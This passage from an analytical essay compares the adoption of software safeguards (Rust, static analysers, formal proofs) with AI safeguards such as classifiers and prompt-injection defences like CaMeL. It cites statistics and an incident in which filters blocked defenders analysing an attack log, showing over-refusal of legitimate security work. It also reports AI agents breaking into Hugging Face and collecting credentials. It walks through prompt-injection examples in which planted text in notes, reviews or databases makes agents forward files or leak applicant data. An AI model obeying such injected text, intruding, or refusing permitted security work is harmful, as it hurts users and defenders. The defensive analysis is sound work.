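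High stakes don't guarantee adoption, though. Nagarakatte and colleagues expected makers of security-critical software to accept SoftBound's 67% overhead, but SoftBound was still not in use by 2013.

AI classifiers became cheap to run much faster than memory protections did. The running cost of Anthropic's classifiers fell about 29-fold in a year, while memory tagging took six years to go from Arm's specification to a default setting on the iPhone. A company that runs its own models can change the model, classifier and serving software together, without waiting for customers to buy new hardware.

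The saving matters most for small models. A Haiku-sized classifier that reads every exchange adds a modest percentage to the cost of running a large model, but it could nearly double the cost of running a model its own size. If a probe sends only one exchange in 20 to the classifier, the overhead for that small model falls to about 5%.

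## Replacing existing systems: memory-safe languages and redesigned AI agents

Some safeguards add little runtime overhead but work only in a system that engineers have rebuilt around them. Memory-safe languages are the best-documented example. They prevent most of the errors that SoftBound and memory tagging are designed to catch, but only in programs written or rewritten in such a language.

### Why C and C++ lasted so long

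Java, which is memory-safe, was popular by the late 1990s, but programmers kept writing operating systems in C and C++, partly for speed. Java and similar languages use a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and frees memory the program no longer needs. This takes time and can interrupt the program at a bad moment. These languages also hide memory addresses, which programmers need when they write code to control a camera or a network chip. Android contains plenty of Java and its relative Kotlin, but *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) describes them as complements to C and C++ rather than substitutes.

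Rust, first released in a stable version in 2015, is a substitute. It has no garbage collector. Every piece of memory has one owner, usually a variable, and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) adds the code that frees the memory when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program can borrow the memory under strict rules. The compiler rejects code that might use memory after freeing it. These checks happen before the program runs, so they don't slow it down, although some checks on array bounds remain while it runs. In the earlier bank example, a Rust program would stop before the customer's ID could spill into the balance. Programmers can mark a block of Rust as "unsafe" to do things the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware.

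Existing code was a bigger obstacle. C, C++ and assembly make up over 70% of the Android platform, according to the Android Open Source Project. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, a 2026 talk on work at the US military research agency DARPA, Wallach quotes an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. In the condition for adoption, an integration cost that large outweighs almost any benefit.

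### Android's strategy for old code

Around 2019, the Android team began writing new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. This sounds like a half-measure, since the old code contains the flaws. Google explained in 2024 why it works better than it sounds. People keep finding and fixing vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit), so code that nobody changes gets safer with age. The decline is roughly exponential:

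density after t years = initial density × e^(−t/L)

L is the average time a vulnerability survives. In Google's own projects L is about 2.5 years, so five-year-old code has e^(−2), or 14%, of its original density of vulnerabilities. That is 7.4 times lower than in new code. Using the longer lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022) measured in open-source software, Google calculated that the density is 3.4 times lower.

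A team that writes a million lines of Rust prevents about seven times as many flaws by using it for new code as by rewriting five-year-old C++. The team has to write the new code anyway, so the extra cost is mostly training and tools for connecting Rust to C++. Google simulated a codebase that doubles every six years and takes ten years to switch new code to a memory-safe language. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell sharply even though the amount of unsafe code was still growing.

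The curve describes only the vulnerabilities people have found, and a flaw in rarely examined code can survive for decades. The strategy therefore depends on people continuing to search the old code and on programmers not changing it much.

### How good the evidence from Android is

Memory-safety errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep reports that their share fell below 20% in 2025. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall simply because other kinds of flaw became more common.

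Rust probably does not account for all of the improvement. Google was also making its C and C++ code safer during these years, and suggests that this may be why the results were even better than in its simulation. The two effects are hard to separate because there is no comparable version of Android without Rust.

In Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, an overflow in unsafe code that it fixed before release. That is a density of 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Google's historical data for C and C++. One bug is a tiny sample, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. Even if the true rate were five times higher, it would be only one per million lines.

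Differences in age and scrutiny are bigger problems for the comparison. The C and C++ figure comes from code that people have been attacking for many years, while most of Google's own Rust in Android dates from 2023 or later. By Google's decay curve, perhaps 40% of the flaws in that Rust code would have come to light by now, which would raise the Rust figure from 0.2 to about 0.5. But that estimate holds only if people search Rust as hard as they search C++, and attackers have good reason to focus on C++, where the bugs usually are. The exact multiple is therefore unreliable, though a very large reduction is still believable because the compiler rejects most of these errors.

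Google also found that Rust made its developers faster. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Engineers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Google compared only its own Android developers, many of whom write both languages, so the gap is unlikely to come entirely from better programmers choosing Rust.

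However, nobody assigned the languages at random, and Rust changes are probably more common in newer parts of the system, which are easier to work on in any language. Vander Stoep also suspects that growing experience with Rust explains much of the improvement in review time between 2023 and 2024, so a team new to Rust should expect a slower first year or two. The figures also come from an enthusiastic adopter evaluating its own decision. If they are even roughly right, they help explain why Rust spread where earlier protections did not, because it seems to save developers work while most safeguards add to it.

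### Translating old code automatically

Some old code is too exposed to attack to leave in place, such as the parts of a program that read untrusted files. DARPA (2024) announced TRACTOR, a programme to translate C into Rust automatically, on the theory that large language models had made this feasible. Six teams began work in June 2025.

Older C-to-Rust translators follow fixed rules and keep the structure of the original code, including its unsafe use of memory. Wallach shows one turning a C program of a few lines into more than 20 lines of unsafe Rust that are harder to read and no safer. Language models can do much better on small programs. It is hard to show that a large translation behaves like the original, because old C programs often have few tests and no specification other than the code.

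*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Reboot, a system that uses AI agents to translate C programs into Rust. The agents first strip features from the C program one at a time until almost nothing is left. They translate that minimal version into Rust, then restore the features one by one, testing the whole program at each step. For six real programs of 6,000 to 23,000 lines, each translation took 28 to 90 hours, cost $460 to $1,780 and needed at most 11 short interventions by a person.

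That is no more than 30 cents a line, compared with the industry estimate of $1,000. All six translations passed every test the agents had been given, but only 62% to 92% of a separate set the agents had never seen. Someone would have to find and fix the remaining differences before replacing a program that people rely on, so the two costs are not for the same result. Most of the translations also ran 28% to 51% slower than the C originals, and run-time memory protections tended not to be widely adopted once their overhead passed about 10%.

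Projects with better tests have gone further. Anthropic reports that one of its engineers used AI agents to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. The agents produced a million lines in under two weeks for about $165,000, or 17 cents a line. The new version passed all of Bun's large existing test suite. Nineteen faults appeared afterwards, and the team fixed them. Anthropic put the new version into its coding assistant, Claude Code, in June 2026, and Willison (2026) quotes the verdict that "barely anyone noticed". Anthropic sells the agents that did the work, so it had an incentive to choose a successful example. The project also started from Zig rather than C, though both languages leave memory management to the programmer.

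A developer of the Ladybird browser used hundreds of small prompts to direct AI agents in porting part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The port took two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust. The developer, quoted in Willison (2026), required both versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. Willison adds that a high-quality existing test suite makes projects of this size much easier.

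Producing Rust code has therefore become far cheaper, but the effort needed to trust it depends on the tests a project already has. Android's strategy of leaving old code alone made sense when rewriting was prohibitively expensive, but that may no longer be true for well-tested programs.

### Redesigning agents to resist prompt injection

Defences against prompt injection range from filters that developers can add to an existing agent to designs that replace its basic structure. The more radical designs offer much stronger protection by keeping untrusted text out of the stream that carries the agent's instructions.

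*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The user says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. If the notes also contain an attacker's instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger, an ordinary agent may obey it.

In April 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives the notes. The quarantined model reads the notes but has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts Bob's address, ordinary software stores it under a label, and the privileged model directs the software to send the document to the address under that label. The attacker's line can no longer cause an extra action because the model that reads it has no tools.

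The attacker could still write a line telling the quarantined model that the attacker's own address is Bob's. The privileged model would then send the requested document to the attacker without seeing the address.

Debenedetti and colleagues closed the gap with a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called it the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. It would handle the request about Bob like this:

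1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract the address, fetch the document, send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, runs the program one step at a time. It calls the quarantined model for the two extraction steps.
3. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from. The address came from the notes, which other people can edit, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted.
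4. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy, for example that documents may go only to known addresses. If the address is unfamiliar, it blocks the message or asks the user.

In CaMeL, the program fixes which actions the agent can take, and the policies restrict which data can go into those actions. Code enforces both protections, so an attacker cannot bypass them by persuasion. But somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users who get too many approval requests will learn to click "yes" without reading them.

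### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* says that the system "effectively solves" the benchmark. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest.

Later tests on AgentDojo with smaller and cheaper models found much larger losses. *AutoDojo* (2026) used automatically generated attacks on five models, three of which appear in the table below. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 models that anyone can download, most of them small enough to run on a single computer.

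| Evaluation | Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoDojo* | GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| *AutoDojo* | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| *AutoDojo* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 15 open models (average) | 59.4% | 24.9% | 16.7% | 0.1% |

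CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in both evaluations, but an agent that fails half of the tasks it used to complete is a poor product. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the drop in completed tasks to the programs the models wrote. For eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of attempts ended without a program that would run.

Better models should lose a smaller share of their tasks. GPT-5.4-mini kept about two thirds of its completed tasks, compared with two fifths for the older GPT-4o-mini. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the losses from their extension of CaMeL shrank as models improved and were modest for the strongest. Xu and colleagues saw no clear trend, but nearly all the models they tested were small. The table therefore probably overstates what a leading model would lose today.

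CaMeL also uses much more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for a typical task with GPT-4o, the largest increase of any defence it compared. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the total rose from 28,000 to 93,700 tokens per task, partly because the models kept trying to repair broken programs. An overhead of 180% or more is higher than SoftBound's 67%, which was already too much for the software industry.

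Even with better models, the privileged model will still have to plan before the untrusted text is read, so it will struggle when that text determines what to do. It can plan for "send Bob the document", but not for "do everything on my to-do list".

Most other defences against prompt injection share this weakness. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, surveyed 41 of them and judged that 34 could not handle tasks of this kind. They also recorded what each would take to run and install:

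| Cost or requirement | Defences (of 41) |
|---|---|
| Adds computing cost | 33 |
| Works as a plug-in | 22 |
| Changes the structure of prompts | 8 |
| Requires replacing the underlying model | 4 |
| Requires large changes to the agent's structure | 7 |

More than half of the defences are plug-ins, so the difficulty of redesigning agents cannot explain why most go unused. That difficulty matters mainly for the strongest defences, since two-model designs are among the seven that need large changes. Wang, Li and colleagues also tested eight defences, though not CaMeL, and none protected agents well while keeping them useful and fast. Simple changes to prompts added almost no delay but gave very little protection, while a more thorough defence called Task Shield tripled the time per task.

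Xu and colleagues propose another design, CapLite, which uses fixed code for its security rules instead of having the model write any of them. The code allows an action only if the user's own request states the recipient, amount or other critical detail. No attack succeeded in 13,935 attempts, and CapLite used fewer tokens than an unprotected agent. But it completed only 28.1% of tasks, hardly more than CaMeL, and it would have to stop and ask about Bob because his address appears only in the notes.

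### Chrome's partial version

In December 2025, Google described the defences for a new feature that lets its Gemini model act inside the Chrome browser. Parker (2025) says in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that one defence was "inspired partially" by the two-model pattern and CaMeL.

Chrome keeps an ordinary planning model that reads web pages and decides what to do next. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal, and can veto it. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot give it instructions directly.

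Chrome also limits which sites the agent may use during a task. The full design has one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A gating function with no access to web content controls which sites go on each list. Google started with a simpler version that tracks only the second list, to see how the limits affected real tasks before tightening them. The agent also asks for confirmation before purchases and other sensitive steps, and a classifier scans pages for injected instructions.

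Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, and a fake review on the shop's page contains instructions to open the user's email and forward the messages. In CaMeL, the review could not add that step to the plan. In Chrome, the planner reads the review and might propose the step. The gating function should keep the email site off the list because it has nothing to do with buying a T-shirt, and the critic should also veto the action. If the review instead contains instructions to choose a more expensive shirt from the same shop, the limit on sites does not help. The remaining defenses are the critic's judgement and the user noticing the price at the confirmation step.

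Chrome has therefore given up CaMeL's central guarantee, that untrusted text cannot add an action. In return, its agent can respond to what it finds on a page, which is most of what people do on the web. Chrome still limits how far an attack can spread, if the gating function chooses the right sites. Parker claims no more than this and calls the planner "inherently vulnerable" to injection.

Leaving out part of CaMeL can remove much of its protection. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran it without its policy checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Even a fixed plan can give an attacker control of the agent. When a user told the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely, the privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction and called the matching tool, so anyone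 who controlled the file could direct the agent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap between agents that were each running CaMeL without policies. One agent read a database of job applicants, a second summarised the results, and a third received the summary and posted it to a colleague. The third agent received an instruction hidden in the database as part of its orders and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Their fix sends data and instructions between agents through separate channels. Few of the attacks in their benchmark exploited the gap, and only 0.2% succeeded before the fix, but an attacker who knew about the gap could target it.

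Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are even harder to protect. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan in advance, with a branch for everything the screen might show. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo tasks, but the agent used only 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one. They report that it kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when allowed five attempts at each task, and 28% on the first attempt. An attacker could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice and get the agent to click it, because the plan already included closing cookie notices. CaMeL's policies do little to prevent this, since the effect of a click depends on what is at that point on the screen.

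Android could adopt Rust gradually because each new component written in it reduces memory errors, even if the rest of the system stays the same. Replacing an agent's components one at a time doesn't bring the same steady benefit, since one remaining path from untrusted text to the planner may be enough to compromise everything the agent does next. Dividing the work by task might be easier. A company could use the strict design for jobs with predictable steps and expensive mistakes, such as paying a regular supplier, and keep an ordinary agent, with fewer permissions, for browsing.

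## False alarms: static analysis and AI safety filters

People may ignore a safeguard that is wrong too often, even if it takes little compute and is easy to install. Static analysis tools have long had this problem. They don't slow a program down or require it to be redesigned, yet for years many programmers who had them largely ignored their warnings.

### Why a static analyser makes mistakes

A static analyser searches code for places that break a rule. One common rule concerns locks, which programs use to stop two tasks from changing the same data at once. A task that takes a lock must release it afterwards, or other tasks that need the data may wait forever. Here is a short example:

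```
if (shared) lock();
update();
if (shared) unlock();
```

The analyser traces the paths the program could take, without running it. Each "if" can go two ways, so a simple analyser finds four paths. On one path, the program takes the lock in the first line and skips the release in the third, so the analyser reports a bug. The bug is real if `update()` can change `shared` from true to false, but if `shared` keeps the same value throughout, that path can never happen and the report is a false positive.

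To find out, the analyser has to examine `update()` and everything that `update()` calls, perhaps across dozens of files. Better analysis settles more of these cases, but Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no tool can answer such questions correctly for every program. The tool's designers therefore have to choose between reporting the cases it can't settle, which will cause false alarms, and ignoring them, which will miss bugs.

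### Selling a bug finder

*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) describes how a group of academics turned their research analyser into a commercial product, Coverity, which had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. When the group had to choose, it usually preferred raising fewer false alarms to finding more bugs.

In their experience, problems began when more than 30% of the reports were false. Customers stopped trusting the tool and began to dismiss true reports that were hard to follow, which reduced their trust further. The company aimed to keep the false share below 20%. The first few reports mattered most, because a customer who saw perhaps three false ones in a row tended to reject the whole product.

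Greater accuracy could not fully solve this, because customers also rejected correct reports. One programmer insisted that the C standard lets a program write one element past the end of an array, a memory error of the kind SoftBound was designed to stop. For many years Coverity left out checks for errors between simultaneous tasks because its engineers could find these errors without much difficulty but could not explain them to many users.

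Bessey and colleagues give no data for the 30% figure, so it is best read as a rule of thumb from people whose income depended on customers using the tool.

Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don’t Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). Sixteen were professionals at one large company, and most of the 20 used an analyser while explaining aloud what they were doing. All 20 thought such tools were worth having, but 14 complained about the output, such as long lists full of false positives, and 15 said the tools fitted badly into their work. The most common complaint, from 19 developers, was that the results did not explain the problem or what to do about it.

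The sample is small, and everyone in it had already tried static analysis, so the interviews reveal little about people who never tried it. They do support Coverity's experience that a correct warning can still fail to get a bug fixed.

### Google's limit on unhelpful warnings

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) describes three failed attempts to get Google's engineers to use FindBugs, an analyser for Java. In 2006 the company ran FindBugs every night and put the results on a web page, which few engineers visited. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 but fixed only 640, or 16% of the warnings reviewed. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. The third system posted warnings as comments on code awaiting review. Google dropped it in 2011, partly because false alarms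 had made developers lose confidence in it.

For its later tools, Google counted a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer took no useful action after seeing it. Even a correct warning counted if nobody understood it well enough to act. A mistaken warning that led someone to tidy up the code did not count.

Google allows fewer effective false positives from checks that interrupt developers more. A check that stops code from compiling should have none, while one that only comments during code review may have up to 10%. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each comment, and if the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks passes 10%, the team switches the analyser off until its author improves it. By January 2018, reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times a day.

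Those clicks also revealed poorly worded messages. About once a week, someone complained that one check was wrong. They were sure of it, but the check was right every time. The team rewrote the message to specify which symbol the function accepted, and the complaints stopped.

### Facebook's move from overnight reports to code review

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) provides evidence on timing from two ways of deploying Infer, an analyser that grew out of academic research. At first, Infer ran once a night on all of Facebook's Android app code. The team picked out 20 to 30 problems and assigned each to the developer who seemed best placed to fix it. The developers fixed almost none of them, although the team believed fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms.

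The team then had Infer comment on each change during review, and developers fixed over 70% of the problems it reported. The analysis and its false-positive rate had not changed.

Developers gave two explanations. When a report arrives the next morning, they have to drop their current task and recall an old one, whereas during review they are already thinking about the code. An overnight report may also go to the wrong person, or concern code whose author has left the company, while a comment on a new change nearly always reaches someone who cares about it.

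The comparison was not a controlled experiment, because the overnight runs covered old code as well as new, while in review Infer normally reports only problems that the change introduces. Google's engineers found that old code that has run for years without causing noticeable problems may contain real bugs that are not worth fixing. Part of the improvement therefore probably came from showing developers different bugs. The near-zero figure also rests on only 20 to 30 reports, although the improvement is too large to be luck.

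Good timing also required fast analysis. A full analysis could take more than an hour, and by then the reviewer might have finished. Distefano and colleagues kept the average run to between 15 and 20 minutes by analysing only the changed code and what it affects.

Warnings had to be accurate even when they appeared at the right time and place. Google's third attempt put FindBugs in code review, where Infer succeeded, but it failed because too many of the warnings were unhelpful. Developers acted on warnings that were mostly right, easy to understand and shown at a useful moment.

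### Why most flags on rare harms are wrong

A refusal from an AI filter is more like a compiler error than a review comment, because a user who disagrees with it cannot carry on anyway. By Google's standard, it should almost never be wrong. That is very hard to achieve when what the filter looks for is rare.

Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. Then

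share of flags that are correct = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful and that the filter catches every one. A million requests then include 10 harmful ones. The first two rows below use the refusal figures from Anthropic's two papers on its classifiers as if they were values of f:

| False-positive rate (f) | False alarms per million requests | Harmful requests caught | Share of flags that are correct |
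|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 10 | 0.26% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.00011% | 1.1 | 10 | 90% |

If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a filter that catches every harmful request but also flags 0.05% of harmless ones would be wrong in 50 of every 51 flags. To meet Google's 10% limit on false alarms in code review, it could wrongly flag only about one in 900,000 harmless requests. The one-in-100,000 rate is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, 17% of the same filter's flags would be correct, up from 2%.

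Coverity's 20% false-positive rate was the share of its warnings that were wrong. For AI filters, the term usually means the share of harmless requests that get flagged. A filter's 0.05% rate therefore looks 400 times better than Coverity's 20%, even though 98% of the filter's warnings in this example are wrong.

A company can tolerate this because the false alarms are spread across many users. Someone who sends 20 requests a day would get one every 100 days on average, whereas a programmer with a bad analyser sees a screen full of them. But the company cannot treat a single flag as good evidence against a user. If it closed every flagged account in this example, about 50 innocent people would lose their accounts for each guilty one.

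### Measurements of over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. Most of the detailed figures for 2025 and 2026 come from Anthropic, which measured its own systems in several different ways:

| System | What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype | Share of traffic refused | about 44% |
| Improved classifiers, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | False positives on real traffic | about 1.74% |
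| Improved classifiers, chemical weapons only | Rise in refusals across 5,000 conversations | 0.38 percentage points |
| Older pair of classifiers, in the 2026 paper | Share of queries refused | 0.073% |
| Probe with second-stage classifier | Share of queries flagged in December 2025 | 0.05% |

The first three results come from Sharma and colleagues and the last two from Cunningham and colleagues, who contrast their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%. The two numbers are not comparable, so they do not establish a sevenfold improvement. The 0.38% is based on conversations and is an increase over a model without classifiers, for a filter that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is based on individual queries, and a conversation can contain many. The 0.38% also amounts to about 19 conversations, so with sampling error alone, the true value could be anywhere from roughly 0.2% to 0.55%.

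The 2026 paper's own figure for the older generation, 0.073%, is a fairer starting point, and the drop from there to 0.05% is about a third. The two-stage cascade without a probe did slightly better than the probe system, at 0.036%.

These rates also depend on the threshold the developer chooses. A classifier produces a score, and the system refuses when the score reaches that threshold. Sharma and colleagues allowed an increase of up to 0.5% in false positives on one public set of conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the same set. Raising the threshold lowers the refusal rate, but it normally lets more attacks through and does not make the classifier any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

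Better training can reduce both kinds of error. After the prototype, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted subjects so that the classifiers learned from more examples of harmless chemistry and biology. They also adjusted the thresholds and made the training examples more varied. On the same weapons topics, the false-positive rate fell from 44% to 1.74%, and a smaller share of attacks succeeded in an automated test.

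An average false-positive rate hides differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more for questions about chemistry than for ordinary traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, wrongly flagged more scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. With a rate of 0.05% across all users, a toxicologist could therefore be wrongly refused every week while a novelist is hardly affected.

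### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

In July 2026, false alarms from AI safety filters hindered people who were responding to an attack. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's computers and left a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained large numbers of real attack commands.

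The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Fortune (2026) noted that the switch drew even more attention than the attack. The title of Bianco's *The safety penalty* (2026) refers to the general problem that restrictions on leading models slow down security teams, while attackers can use models without them.

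A more accurate text classifier would not necessarily have helped. The log did contain attack commands, and an attacker seeking help might have submitted the same ones. The request was legitimate because of who sent it and why, which the filter could not reliably determine.

The evidence is limited because Hugging Face did not name the commercial models or say how many requests they refused. Bao (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf later wrote that the blocked tool was built on Anthropic's Claude Code. Bao also identifies the replacement as a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had extended, not GLM-5.2 itself. Hugging Face's business depends on downloadable models, so it gains when they look useful. Still, the company wrote in its disclosure that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised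 other defenders to have a suitable model ready on their own machines before an incident.

### Alternatives to refusing

Checking each flag a second time, as Anthropic's two-stage systems do, can make false alarms less disruptive. In the trial of Anthropic's probe, only about one suspicious exchange in 110 would have ended in a refusal. Facebook's analyser for security flaws, Zoncolan, sent its warnings during code review to an on-call security engineer, who decided whether to raise them with the programmer. Facebook accepted more false alarms for security flaws than for other bugs because missing a security flaw could do more damage.

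Another option is to give the user a weaker answer instead of none. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards for biology and hacking sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 5 later replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that Opus 5 is generally capable but would give a malicious user less help with biology than Fable 5.

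In the condition for adoption, routing lowers F, the cost of false positives, so a company can use a filter that flags more requests. Anthropic seems to have done this. Its early data, reported by the website Tech Jack Solutions, showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. If the true figure was close to 5%, it was far above the refusal rates of the earlier classifiers, though a session can include many requests and these safeguards also cover hacking. Some developers complained that ordinary questions about servers and system settings triggered the fallback, but nobody has published a count. Routing helps specialists least, because they may be paying for the ability that the weaker model lacks.

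Anthropic at first kept Fable 5's safeguards against helping to develop frontier language models invisible to users. In a statement that Willison quotes, it said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them, while invisible ones could be targeted more narrowly and so produce "very few false positives". It then called hiding the safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and made those requests fall back openly to Opus 4.8 as well. A user who never learns of a false alarm cannot rephrase the question, switch to another product or complain. Google's "Not useful" button improved its analysers only because developers could see the warnings.

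For specialists, the most direct remedy is vetted access: a company checks who a customer is, then relaxes the filter. Anthropic lets some users reach models whose output its weapons classifiers do not restrict, and OpenAI gives approved researchers more permissive settings. Vetting supplies the information that was missing in Hugging Face's case. Harmful requests should also be much rarer among approved security teams than among the public, so an even smaller share of the flags on their requests would be correct.

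But a company under attack has no time to wait for approval, so vetting would help only those that had applied beforehand. Attackers would also have a reason to steal vetted accounts. The agents that broke into Hugging Face collected login credentials, and an intruder who did the same at an approved security firm might gain access to a model with fewer restrictions.

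## Specifications and expert labour: formal methods and verified AI

Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas a static analyser has to guess about the cases it can't settle. But somebody has to write the specification, and until recently highly trained people also had to write most of the proof by hand.

### A specification, a program and a proof

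Here is part of the software for an imaginary cash machine:

```
if amount <= balance:
    balance = balance - amount
    pay out amount
```

The specification assumes that `balance` and `amount` are both zero or more at the start. It requires `balance` to be zero or more at the end.

The proof has two cases. If the amount is no larger than the balance, the new balance is the old one minus the amount, which cannot be negative. If the amount is larger, the program changes nothing, and the balance was not negative to begin with. These cases cover every possible amount, so the requirement always holds, whereas a tester could have tried only some of the amounts.

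However, a machine that never pays out also meets this specification, as does one that empties the account and keeps the money. To rule them out, the specification needs another line requiring the machine to pay any amount the balance covers and deduct exactly that much. Even then, nothing requires the machine to check that the card belongs to the person using it, so a thief could empty the account and the proof would still be correct.

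### The argument over program proofs

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians trust a proof because colleagues read it, look for mistakes and use it in their own work. This takes time. One famous false proof stood for eleven years, and three eminent mathematicians each believed at some point that they had proved Fermat's Last Theorem. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought nobody would read a program's proof so closely, and imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification.

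They also pointed out that people's wishes for a program are informal while a specification is formal, so no proof can show that the specification matches those wishes. Real specifications are enormous and keep changing. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. They saw no reason to expect an old proof to apply after a change of even one line.

Edsger Dijkstra, a computer scientist who championed proofs, called the paper "very ugly" in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages* and replied that proofs had plainly raised people's confidence in some programs. Leslie Lamport, in his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), accepted several of the paper's observations but objected that it contrasted sensible engineers with the most naive believers in verification, as if there were nothing in between. In another *Letter to the Editor*, Pomerantz (1979),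 a business manager, thanked the journal for explaining why not to seek proofs of the company's programs.

The argument about readers is weaker now. De Millo and colleagues thought fully automatic verifiers were out of the question, but a computer can check a proof without being able to find one. If a small, trustworthy program checks every step, nobody has to read all 20,000 lines. The argument about the informal step is still as strong. Dijkstra himself, in *In reply to comments*, used the term "pleasantness problem" for the question of whether a system that meets the specification is the one we would like to have.

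In *Seven Myths of Formal Methods*, Hall (1990) defended the field by shifting the emphasis from proofs to specifications. Hall's company, Praxis, had written a 340-page formal specification for a set of software tools and then about 58,000 lines of code, without proving anything. Writing the specification exposed decisions that programmers would otherwise have made on their own, such as whether deleting a task's last document should also delete the task. Hall conceded that complete proofs were probably too expensive for all but the most critical systems, and that "the specification might be wrong".

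Hall also reported much higher productivity than the company's usual estimates, but this is weak evidence because nobody had built the same system with and without formal methods. It did not persuade most of the industry. Four years later, *Seven more myths of formal methods* (Bowen and Hinchey, 1994) reported that the vast majority of potential users were still not using formal methods.

### Chips, railways and a small kernel

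Chip makers had a stronger reason to try. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give wrong answers to some divisions. It used a lookup table to divide, and Intel said a faulty script had left out five entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) instead traces the fault to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition, which left out 16 entries, five of which caused the errors. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. Harrison (2003), in *Intel's Successes with Formal Methods*, warned that a similar bug might cost even more, because Intel by then brought new products into mass production much faster.

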